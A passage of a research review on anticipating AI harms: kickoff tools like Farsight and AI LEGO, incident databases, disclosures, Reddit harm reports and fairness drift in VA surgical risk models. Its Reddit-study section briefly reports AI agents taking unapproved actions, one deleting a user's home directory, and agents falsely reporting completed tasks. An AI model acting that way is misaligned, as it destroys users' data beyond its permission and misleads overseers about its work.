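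The experiment involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summarizer without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a tool that detects toxic text, using one of three aids. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm modelling with a published list of harm types. Everyone then listed the harms of an article summarizer, again without help. Some participants also tried a second aid afterwards, on a maths tutor, so the researchers split the participants into six conditions of seven people.

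People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in their last unaided list than in their first, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each change differed from zero but did not compare the tools directly with the guide, though that comparison would probably have favoured the tools too. Three guide users listed fewer harms afterwards, and the researchers suspect that the guide had tired some people, which would explain part of the difference.

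Wang and colleagues write that the full version outperformed the lighter one on every measure, but the unaided counts they report rose more with the lighter one. With 14 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a team with little time has no clear reason to prefer the full version, which takes more work.

Participants listed about four more harms with the tools than with the guide. This result is less impressive because the tools generated harms, and participants could copy the ones they agreed with.

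Seven raters then scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters scoring each one. Four of the seven had co-written the paper, but none of the raters knew which aid had produced which harm. None of the aids significantly changed average likelihood or severity. However, the raters barely agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, the harm that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation received likelihood scores of 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With so little agreement, the scores could hide a real improvement or decline in quality.

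The recordings of people thinking aloud are arguably better evidence that the exercise helped. Before it, most participants started from ways the model could fail. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use it and for what, with all three aids, including the guide. Full Farsight did the most to make people consider indirect stakeholders and knock-on harms. One participant, shown the idea that personnel departments might screen job applicants with the toxicity detector, reasoned that it would wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups, damaging the company's diversity hiring. In the benefits example, the equivalent is moving from noting that the score may be inaccurate to considering a landlord who doesn't get the rent. Nobody knows how long the change lasts, because participants made their final list straight after the exercise.

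### Matching a project to past incidents

Farsight finds relevant incidents by comparing texts. A language model converts each of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It does the same for the user's prompt. The tool then compares the prompt with each report using the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

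cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the texts are very similar. The researchers tried 1,000 random prompts to set two cut-offs, which sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. The warning symbol shows how many reports are remotely relevant and how many are moderately relevant, and the sidebar lists up to 30 of the most similar reports.

Real cases can persuade people who would dismiss a hypothetical one, but similar wording is a poor guide to risk. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, a teacher who writes a prompt for giving feedback on essays gets articles that are mostly about students cheating. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features, partly because of such mismatches. The method can also miss new kinds of harm, because a system that could cause one may resemble few past reports. The symbol would then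 give no warning when one would be most useful.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to match on substance as well as wording. Their system draws on 2,034 incidents and describes each incident and each product by eight attributes, such as type of technology, field of use, scale and target users. It scores each pair as follows:

score = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × text similarity + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident share attribute i and 0 if they don't, each β is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, followed by field of use at 1.058. An incident that scores 0.20 with neither attribute matching would score 0.70 if both matched.

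Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's suggestions for 50 products with those of a method that used text similarity alone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the RiskLens incident as more relevant in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86.2 percent. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens suggested a case in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations, while the text method suggested a dispute over an image generator's training data. The rate was similar, at 85.3 percent, for products that appeared after the training period.

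The main weakness is that GPT-4o also produced the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens reproduces GPT-4o's ratings. One of the authors judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent, which is reassuring, but an author is not an independent judge.

In a separate study, 21 people, mostly familiar with AI from their studies or research, used RiskLens to plan a risk assessment. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities surveyed, but the study had no control group, and two hours of thinking about risk might have had the same effect without the tool. Participants complained that the comparison left out vulnerable groups, national law, existing safeguards and whether a fix was feasible. The researchers added 13 such attributes, and the system then won 91.4 percent of comparisons, up from 86.2 percent. They had also changed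 the judge's criteria to reflect the same complaints, so the increase doesn't show that the suggestions improved.

For the benefits agency, a hiring tool that rejected people with foreign documents may be a better warning than another benefits tool with a strong appeals process.

### Dividing the work within a team

Farsight's users worked alone, but a kickoff usually involves people who understand different parts of a project. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of passing a technical plan to colleagues without technical training. A developer fills in blocks for eight stages of the system's life, from early design decisions to user feedback. A product manager and a designer then check each block against a list of questions for that stage. In the full version, a language model also comments on the plan in the role of invented stakeholders, or personas.

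Eighteen practitioners formed six teams, each with one developer, one product manager and one designer. The six product managers and six designers reviewed plans with each of three aids.

| Aid | Average number of harmful design choices found | Median likelihood score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a harm-modelling table | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with checklists | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with checklists and personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

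These results are better than Farsight's in one respect, because the raters also judged the harms found with AI LEGO to be more likely. Severity did not change significantly. The raters were two of the authors, who did not know which aid had produced each harm. They agreed moderately well at first, with kappas of 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity, and then settled their differences through discussion and a written rubric. A kickoff team could do the same, because two people who score harms for the register without first agreeing on what a 4 means are likely to disagree, as the Farsight raters did.

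Each team's members were strangers who worked in separate video sessions, so the experiment tested whether a well-organized document helps a reviewer and left out the arguments people have in a real meeting. Some participants preferred the ordinary document because it let them explore more freely. Although the researchers adapted the scenarios from real incidents, they scored the lists of harms on number, likelihood and severity, not on whether reviewers had spotted the harm that actually happened.

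### Tracing harms to decisions the team can change

A long list of harms is hard to act on if nobody knows which design decision would cause each one. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, approach this by starting from five kinds of bias. Representation bias, for example, comes from data that leave some people out, and measurement bias comes from using a poor stand-in for what matters. They wrote 40 short scenarios with help from a language model, each showing one kind of bias in a diagnosis or hiring system from the position of one stakeholder, such as a patient, a marginalized group of applicants or a developer. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40.

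For patients, diminished health and well-being ranked first or tied for first under every type of bias. For job applicants, the main concern was usually lost opportunity. Some combinations of system and bias drew less obvious answers. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy, 63 percent of responses about the affected patient group included being denied the chance to define their own identity. An engineer who thinks of measurement bias as an accuracy problem might not list that harm.

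The statistical support is weak. For each of eight pairs of field and stakeholder, the researchers tested whether the mix of harms differed between kinds of bias. Only one test, for patient groups, gave a p-value below 0.05. Four more fell between 0.05 and 0.10, which the researchers accept as exploratory. If no differences existed, eight tests would average fewer than one result below 0.10, so getting five suggests that some differences are real. But many harms had very few votes, so the p-values are rough. The results are also opinions about invented cases. ECHO can suggest questions about each design decision, but it can't estimate how often a bias causes a harm.

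Sometimes a team needs to reconsider whether to build a system at all. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Mismatches* that many systems fail because the task needs better performance than the available data can support. They studied 774 cases, 261 of harm and 513 other uses of AI, and used them to develop seven grids. The central grid compares the performance a team can realistically expect with the minimum needed to create value and avoid harm. Moderate accuracy is good enough for a voicemail transcript but not for a court record. Other grids cover differences between groups, the severity of errors, data quality, factors missing from the data, users' tolerance of errors and how easily people can detect and fix them.

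If the benefits agency decides it can accept wrongly withholding payment from 1 percent of eligible applicants, but similar tools wrongly flag 5 percent, the team would have a reason to stop before anyone writes code. It could also change the concept, for instance by continuing to pay people during investigations, which would make each error less severe without making the model more accurate.

This is the only one of the newer designs built around deciding whether to go ahead. Its weakness is that it relies on estimates, and a team that likes its idea may be too optimistic about expected performance. Saxena and colleagues assessed the method by applying it to six cases themselves, and people who already know how a project ended can easily place it in the high-risk corner of a grid. They also excluded deliberate misuse, so the grids would not help the agency identify the caseworker who looks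 up a neighbour. A kickoff needs a separate step for that.

### Who takes part, and who speaks

Most kickoffs rely on staff and perhaps outside experts. Tantalaki and colleagues argue that experts can narrow the range of harms a team considers, while laypeople notice everyday consequences. The Farsight ratings partly support this, since even people with responsible AI experience disagreed about which harms were serious. But lay participants make mistakes that experts probably would not. For example, some of the students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

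It makes sense to ask each group about what it knows. A data scientist can estimate how often the benefits tool will misread a foreign document. An applicant can explain what six weeks without payment would do to a household, and is a better judge of severity than the data scientist or a panel of ethicists. Tantalaki and colleagues likewise propose that experts and stakeholders assess likelihood and severity after lay participants suggest harms.

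The participants in these experiments were technology workers, researchers and students, none of them recruited because an AI system had affected them. Some students will have been patients or job applicants, but they were responding to a story, not describing their own experience. The studies therefore can't show how much affected people would add. Amsterdam did consult welfare recipients early about a real system, in a case described later.

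Attendance also achieves little if people keep quiet. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) describe a format designed to prevent this, which they piloted at a company, with AI researchers and with students. Each person writes privately about an AI scenario, with deliberately little room on the page, and chooses the one risk that seems most important. Everyone then sits in a circle and reads their text aloud, without adding explanations, while the others take notes. The group produces recommendations the same way, and each person ends by reading out one that somebody else suggested. A manager can't dominate the readings by talking longer. Because each person contributes only one risk, the format is better for setting priorities than for building a full list.

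Klein's premortem also begins with private writing, and it has some experimental support. Klein cites *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying reasons for it. The experiments suggest that certainty about the outcome changes people's explanations more than whether they look forwards or backwards. That would support having the leader announce bluntly that the project has failed. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than alternatives such as listing pros and cons did. This is useful in an overconfident team, but neither study shows that the reasons people gave were the ones that mattered, or that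 their plans improved.

### Language models as contributors

Most of these tools use a language model to suggest harms. An early example was AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tang and colleagues describe it as generating examples of harm for particular stakeholders in a given scenario. Wang and colleagues note that its evaluation consisted of interviews with responsible-AI researchers.

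AI LEGO provides the strongest evidence for using a model. Adding personas to the checklists raised the average from 3.7 to 5.6, and reviewers said the personas helped most when they worked alone or knew little about the field. In the Farsight study, the tool suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to victims. Some participants dismissed the idea, but others said that far-fetched suggestions helped them think about who else might use a system.

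A model can also make a team's thinking more uniform. Wu and colleagues warn that personas may repeat common assumptions from the training data and are unlikely to reveal problems rooted in lived experience. An invented applicant from group B may sound convincing without revealing why the agency's form confuses people, so teams could feel that they have consulted group B when they haven't. The models in these studies are now well behind the best available (Farsight used Google's PaLM 2). Newer ones would probably make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but their more fluent personas might make the false sense of consultation worse.

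It seems safer for people to write their own lists before they consult the model, so that its suggestions add to their ideas instead of replacing them. None of the experiments compared this order with the reverse on the same system, which would be a useful test and easy to run.

### From longer lists to less harm

Farsight and AI LEGO both produced longer lists of harms, and there is a reasonable argument that longer lists would make systems safer. If average severity stays the same while the list grows, the number of severe harms on it should grow too. If one listed harm in ten is severe, for example, a list of five has a 41 percent chance of including at least one severe harm, and a list of eight has a 57 percent chance. The benefits agency needs to think of the resettlement problem only once to start collecting the right data.

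Identifying an extra harm helps only if the harm is real and the team isn't already dealing with it. Someone then has to pick it out and change the design or monitor for it, and the change has to work. The experiments cover only the first part of this process, and the Farsight ratings suggest that the next step, picking out harms, is difficult. If a team can act on three harms, a longer list helps only if the team can tell which three matter most, and raters who disagree as much as Farsight's would choose very different ones.

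Long lists of harms can also have drawbacks. Farsight offered no ways to prevent the harms it raised, and several participants found this frustrating. One felt anxious about misuse that they could do little to stop. Another worried that people have an "empathy quota" and that the exercise might use it up on minor matters. Wang and colleagues compare this to hospital alarms, which staff ignore when most require no action. Some participants responded constructively by proposing an appeals process or human review, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature at all. They made these statements in a study session, about a product they were not really building.

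A better measure of a kickoff would be the number of harms that led to a change in the design, the monitoring plan or the decision to launch. By that measure, a team that lists six harms and acts on four does better than one that lists 20 and acts on none.

### Evidence from real projects

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes closer to that measure. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields reviews the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only when the process is complete, so the exercise reaches people who ignore optional checklists, like the Google engineer.

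*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) evaluated the review process's first year with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 77 percent), and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, there was no comparison group, and researchers may have wanted to sound cooperative. Even so, unlike the laboratory studies, the evaluation provides evidence that an early exercise can change real plans. This may not apply to companies, where product teams have launch deadlines and the reviewers may work for the same employer.

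Showing that a kickoff reduces harm would require a much larger study. If 10 percent of projects cause an incident in their first year and a kickoff halves that rate, a trial that randomly assigned projects to a kickoff or to normal practice would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few organizations start that many AI projects in a year, and fewer would agree to skip the exercise for half of them. But design changes are common enough to study with a few dozen projects. A company could introduce kickoffs in some departments a few months before others, have outsiders compare the plans before and after, and check a year later whether the changes were still in place.

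## Predicted harms compared with recorded incidents

A trial of kickoffs would take at least a year. Some researchers have worked more quickly by using existing documents. They sort written predictions of harm and incidents reported in the news into the same categories, then compare each category's share of the predictions with its share of the incidents. If misuse makes up 5% of the predictions but 20% of the incidents, people may be paying it too little attention.

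But the shares can differ even when nobody overlooked anything. Suppose the benefits agency's register has ten rows, one of them about staff targeting individuals, and 20 of its first 50 incidents are of that kind. Misuse is then 10 percent of the predictions and 40 percent of the incidents, although the team foresaw every case at the kickoff. The studies below also had no records of real kickoffs, so each uses some other document as a stand-in for a team's predictions.

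### Model cards and researchers' lists

Many models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, come with a model card that describes what the model does and where it may fail. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of these cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the template's default text in 52,983 of those. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks and then merged similar ones, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

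They compared the developers' risks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contained 967 risks from 43 frameworks written mostly by researchers, and the AI Incident Database, which contained 869 incidents. The table shows each category as a percentage of its column.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81 | about 40 | 51 |
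| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1 | 7 | 2 |

The first row combines bias and toxic content with technical failures. Bias and toxic content account for 44 percent of the risks developers predicted and 27 percent of recorded incidents. Technical failures account for 37 percent of predicted risks and 24 percent of incidents. Developers therefore concentrate on problems that cause about half of all recorded incidents.

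Malicious use and misinformation together make up 35 percent of recorded incidents, but 23 percent of the risks researchers predicted and 14 percent of those developers predicted. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues call them the largest share of incidents, which is true only if these two categories are combined and the others are counted separately. Most of the malicious use was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

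The researchers' gap on malicious use is only 5 points, and part of it may arise because people sorted the repository's risks while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. In a test on the repository, GPT-4o put 32 risks, about 3 percent of the total, under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere. A similar tendency with incidents could explain more than half of the researchers' gap, but it could not explain the developers' gap of 18 points.

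The developers' figures have a different weakness, which is that the 37,401 mentions include copies, so a sentence pasted into a thousand model cards counts a thousand times. Developers also write model cards for a component without knowing what others will build with it. A kickoff team knows who will use its system and for what, so it ought to predict misuse better than these figures suggest.

### Filings written for investors

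A model card may have been published after the incidents it is compared with, so it can't show whether anyone gave a warning in time. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked the order of events using the regular filings in which companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks. They sorted 9,001 incidents and the AI risks in 18,229 filings into 24 types, using language models for most of the sorting. They then selected the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after.

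In 50 percent of these cases, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 44.5 percent it disclosed the type both times, and in 5 percent only afterwards. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and for 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and concentration of power.

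In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk the company had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk in either filing.

Filings are weak evidence of what a team foresaw, because companies need to disclose only material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, some of which involved injured workers. Someone at Amazon had very likely considered that a warehouse robot might hurt a worker. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. Harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim against the company, so the 2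 percent figure may reflect who can sue more than what engineers foresaw.

Disclosure of a risk is weak evidence that a team foresaw the harm. In August 2018 Microsoft warned investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might contain biased information. That November, a study found that Microsoft's face-analysis software rated Black basketball players as showing more negative emotions than white players. The incident counts as disclosed, although the warning would not have helped anyone at Microsoft find the problem.

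Companies also seem to add warnings when other companies do. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times. Of these disclosures, 27 percent came in the first quarter of 2024, and only 6 percent came within a year after the company had a similar incident. The share of incidents whose type the company had not disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, probably more because standard wording spread than because companies got better at foreseeing harms.

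### Harm to people who never used the system

Incident records can also show who gets hurt and how, which is more useful to a kickoff than the share of incidents in each category. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, more than any other cause. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Several magazines closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed their editors.

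An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that most harm fell on the person using the system and little of it was malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. Causes also varied by type of output. False statements presented as fact were a prevalent cause for systems that write text, while malicious use was the most common cause for images, audio and video. A team building a voice generator should therefore spend more of its kickoff on impersonation than a team building a document summarizer.

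Some harms required both a model error and a human error. For example, AI-generated falsehoods reached a court because a person failed to check the model's output. A harm statement that covers only the model's error would leave out the human check, where it is easier to intervene.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, found a related pattern in 1,331 incidents involving children. Harm coincided more often with misuse or with failures of deployment and governance than with defects in the model. The coders agreed only moderately on the causes, and the researchers treat the finding as provisional, but individual cases illustrate it. At a Baltimore-area high school, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Image classifiers often make such mistakes, but this one was dangerous because nobody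 had to confirm the alert before armed police responded.

A text search for incidents similar to the benefits tool would probably miss this case, although the mechanism is the same. In both, a routine error becomes severe because of what the institution does next. Tang and colleagues added failure mechanisms to their matching scheme after their user study, which should help teams find such parallels.

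### What incident databases leave out

All these comparisons depend on which incidents reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters:

1. The harm has to be detectable.
2. Someone has to recognize that AI was involved.
3. A record has to exist and survive.
4. The record has to reach someone who reports it.
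5. The database has to pick up the report.
6. The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound with each filter. If a dramatic chatbot failure has an 80 percent chance of passing each one, about 26 percent of such failures will be recorded. If a slow, hard-to-trace harm has a 50 percent chance each time, fewer than 2 percent of such harms will be. The harm to eligible applicants in group B who lose weeks of income would probably be of this second kind. Each applicant would know about one delayed payment, and few would know that a score had caused it.

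The databases also collect reports differently. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, which editors review, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to filter news stories and groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns a week later may count as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218.

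The share of incidents classed as malicious use can vary widely with the choice of records. It is 22 percent in the model-card study and 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents in the securities study, although both use the same seven broad categories. Among the 1,901 incidents matched to filings, the share falls to 8 percent, largely because reports of scams often name no AI company. The studies also cover different periods and sort incidents differently, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much AI harm is malicious.

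Changes in incident counts over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Rising counts can also reflect wider use. If reported incidents double while use quadruples, the number of reports per use falls by half.

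For judging kickoffs, the most serious omission from incident data is harm that a team foresaw and prevented. Suppose bias and fraud would each cause 100 incidents if nobody did anything. Teams foresee the bias and prevent 80 of those cases, but overlook the fraud. The database then contains 20 cases of bias and 100 of fraud, and the teams appear to have worried too much about bias. If they then dropped their bias checks, the other 80 cases would return. The data can't show whether developers' heavy emphasis on bias is excessive or is part of the reason bias is not a larger share of incidents. The gaps between predicted and recorded harms are therefore a reason to add questions about misuse, but not to remove questions about fairness. Providers' reports on misuse do include some harm they stopped, as a later section describes.

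### Early warnings on social media

People often complain online long before journalists or regulators take an interest. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 as describing harms from AI or anxiety about them, then grouped the harms into 12 categories and 47 subtypes without starting from an existing list.

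The result fully covered 13 of the 24 risk types in MIT's scheme, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including concentration of power. It also included harms that the MIT scheme lacks. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both surges were visible within days. Other posts described AI agents taking unapproved actions. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, and others found that agents had falsely reported completing tasks.

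The method is noisy. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected and found that 15 did not describe an AI harm. At that rate, the model would have mistakenly selected roughly 170,000 posts in the full set. They also found one missed harm among 50 posts it had rejected. Because the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected, it may have missed around 100,000. The reported recall (the share of relevant posts found) of 97 percent comes from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. In the full collection it could be nearer 80 percent, though one missed post is too few for a firm estimate.

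Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70 percent of the selected posts concern harm to the person posting. The posts are likely to under-represent people who never used the system, the group Li and colleagues found most often in incident reports. Rowe and colleagues leave open whether users' anxieties predict real harm.

The benefits agency could best use posts like these as leads. If several applicants on a claimants' forum wrote that foreign birth certificates always caused delays, the agency could compare documents in its random sample that week. It might learn where to look months earlier than it would from a newspaper, though it couldn't judge from the posts how common the problem was.

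### Naming a category and predicting an event

A team can predict the right category of harm without foreseeing any of the incidents in it. For example, one entry in the model-card catalog, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces". That could refer to a romance scam, a fake political speech or an actor losing work, and each would need a different safeguard.

In the securities study, the share of incidents whose type of risk companies had not disclosed depends on how broadly the types are defined. It is 50 percent with 24 types, 42 percent with seven broad categories, and 26 percent if any mention of AI harm counts as disclosure. In a check of 94 incidents counted as disclosed both before and after, almost half of the matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Tesla's warnings were more specific, describing crashes involving its driver-assistance features.

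A stricter test is whether the warning was specific enough for somebody to know what to check. "The tool may wrongly flag eligible people with foreign documents more often" passes, because the agency can measure that rate before launch and every quarter afterwards. Researchers could apply this test to real kickoffs by collecting dated harm registers and having outsiders compare them a year later with incidents, near misses and harms the team had prevented. This would avoid most of the problems with model cards and filings.

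### Prompts to add to a kickoff

Several prompts follow from the gaps in these records. Nobody has tested whether this set leads to better registers, but each prompt takes only a few minutes to ask.

| Prompt | Possible answer for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| How could someone use the system, or its name, to cheat or target people? | Scammers tell applicants they have been flagged and ask for bank details |
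| What false belief could it spread, and who would act on it? | A landlord hears that a tenant was flagged and assumes fraud |
| Who could be hurt without ever using it? | Children in a household whose payment stops |
| What happens immediately after an error, and who can stop it? | Payment stops before anyone has checked the documents |
| What harm could build up without a single newsworthy event? | Eligible people in group B gradually stop applying |
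| Which harms would cost us nothing? | Unpaid relatives spend hours helping applicants appeal |
| Who would suffer if we changed the system or switched it off? | Applicants wait longer because the agency has too few caseworkers to do without it |

If the system can act on its own, the team should also ask how users would find out what it had done and how they would stop it.

A team with only half an hour could start with the first and fourth prompts. The first addresses the largest gap in developers' risk lists. The fourth is often the easiest to act on, since remedies such as continuing payments during an investigation don't require a better model.

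## Studies that track fairness over time

The value of checking the fairness figures in a harm register every quarter depends on how much fairness gaps change after launch, and few researchers have followed a model long enough to find out. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did so in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using a decade of surgical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans.

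### Ten years of surgical predictions

The records cover 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients from 2013 to 2023. Davis and colleagues used the 2013 cases to train three models that estimate a patient's risk of dying, being readmitted unexpectedly or developing pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models follow the design of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and do not use race as an input. Each has a fixed cut-off above which a patient counts as high-risk, such as 8.8 percent for readmission. The researchers measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

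They left one version of each model as it was in 2013. They kept a second version up to date with a procedure that considered only the patient population as a whole:

1. A running check of the model's calibration takes in new cases as they arrive.
2. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method described earlier, raises an alert when calibration gets worse.
3. The recent cases in ADWIN's window become the data for an update.
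4. A statistical test chooses the mildest change that works. The options are to leave the model alone, shift all its scores up or down, stretch or compress them as well, or adjust them more flexibly.

These changes are recalibrations, which convert a model's scores into more accurate probabilities without retraining it. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice (in 2014 and 2018), the readmission model six times (twice in 2014, once in 2017, once in 2018 and twice in 2020) and the pneumonia model four times (in 2014, in 2016 and twice in 2020). Four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2014, the first year after training, and four in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

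Without updates, accuracy and calibration declined in all three models. Updating kept calibration steady but restored overall accuracy only in the readmission model. The effects on fairness were more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | No drift reported | Widened; updating slowed this but did not fully reverse it |
| Readmission | Stable | Widened; updating brought it back near its starting level |
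| Pneumonia | Widened; updating did not close it | Widened; updating had no detectable effect |

The pneumonia model's gap by race is the clearest case of fairness drift that ordinary maintenance did not fix. In the 2013 test data, accuracy was 1.3 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, so the gap probably closed and then reopened in favor of White patients. A monitor that tracked only the size of the gap would have shown an improvement at first. Updating the model raised accuracy for both groups but left the new gap in place.

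### When measures of fairness disagree

Accuracy can be a poor guide to who benefits from a model. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity, the percentage of real cases it flags, was 18 points lower for women (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 34). Pneumonia is so rare that a model that never predicted it would be about 98 percent accurate while missing every case. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects patients who were correctly left unflagged, and women had fewer complications. Since women started ahead on accuracy, the widening gap by sex apparently means that men fell further behind, though many readers would assume the opposite.

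The unmaintained pneumonia model's accuracy gap between men and women widened while its calibration gap narrowed, so it became less fair by one measure and fairer by the other. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, who had started with slightly worse calibration. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger calibration gap than in the unmaintained model. Someone who looked only at that gap would conclude that the update had done harm, although calibration didn't get worse for either sex.

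Updating also made the readmission model more accurate but lowered its sensitivity below the 2013 level. A likely reason is that readmissions fell from 9.3 to 7.3 percent of cases. The old model would then have overstated risk and flagged more patients, catching more readmissions but also raising more false alarms. A hospital that phones high-risk patients after discharge might reasonably prefer that trade-off.

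### What the VA results can support

The researchers applied these models to past records and not in patient care, so the study can't show how doctors' reactions to a prediction would have changed the results. It also measures the models' performance and not patients' health, so it doesn't show whether the wider gaps would have hurt anyone.

Some groups were small even in a dataset this large. The researchers could compare only Black and White patients by race, and women accounted for 9 percent of cases. The initial sex gap in the mortality model's sensitivity could have been anywhere from about 22 points against women to about 22 points in their favour. The study also had 108 possible trends (nine measures, three models, two pairs of groups and two versions), and about one would pass its 1 percent significance threshold by chance. Chance could therefore explain any single result, but it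 is unlikely to explain the repeated drift in accuracy.

### How an update can widen a gap

Davis and colleagues suggest that updating helped men's calibration more because men outnumbered women ten to one. To see how this can happen, suppose nine in ten applicants scored by the benefits tool belong to group A. The tool understates group A's risk by 2 percentage points on average and overstates group B's by 1. Across all applicants, the scores are too low by an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 points, so recalibrating on the pooled data adds 1.7 points to every score.

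Group A's error falls from 2 points to 0.3, but group B's rises from 1 point to 2.7, which pushes more eligible people in group B over the cut-off. The update still looks like a great success because the average error across all applicants drops from 1.9 points to about 0.5.

Full retraining can cause similar problems. *Time to Fake It* (2026) examines deepfake detectors that are trained on one dataset after another. After the eleventh round of training, the detectors had often become less fair across demographic groups on the earlier datasets. In some cases, more elaborate training methods produced less fair detectors than simply continuing to train on each new dataset. These are laboratory results, but many organizations also retrain on their most recent data.

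Recalibrating each group separately would fix the problem in the example, but it requires enough data on each group and makes a person's score depend on group membership. Many US lenders avoid such methods because they fear breaking discrimination law, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Another approach, described by a few interviewees, is to build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the target. An organization could do the same, on a smaller scale, whenever it updates a model.

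The obstacle to reducing disparities is often reluctance to give up any accuracy. One vendor told Black and colleagues that lenders may let a model degrade by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. It is hard to see why they would accept a loss of that size in one case but not the other.

### Testing whether an update helped

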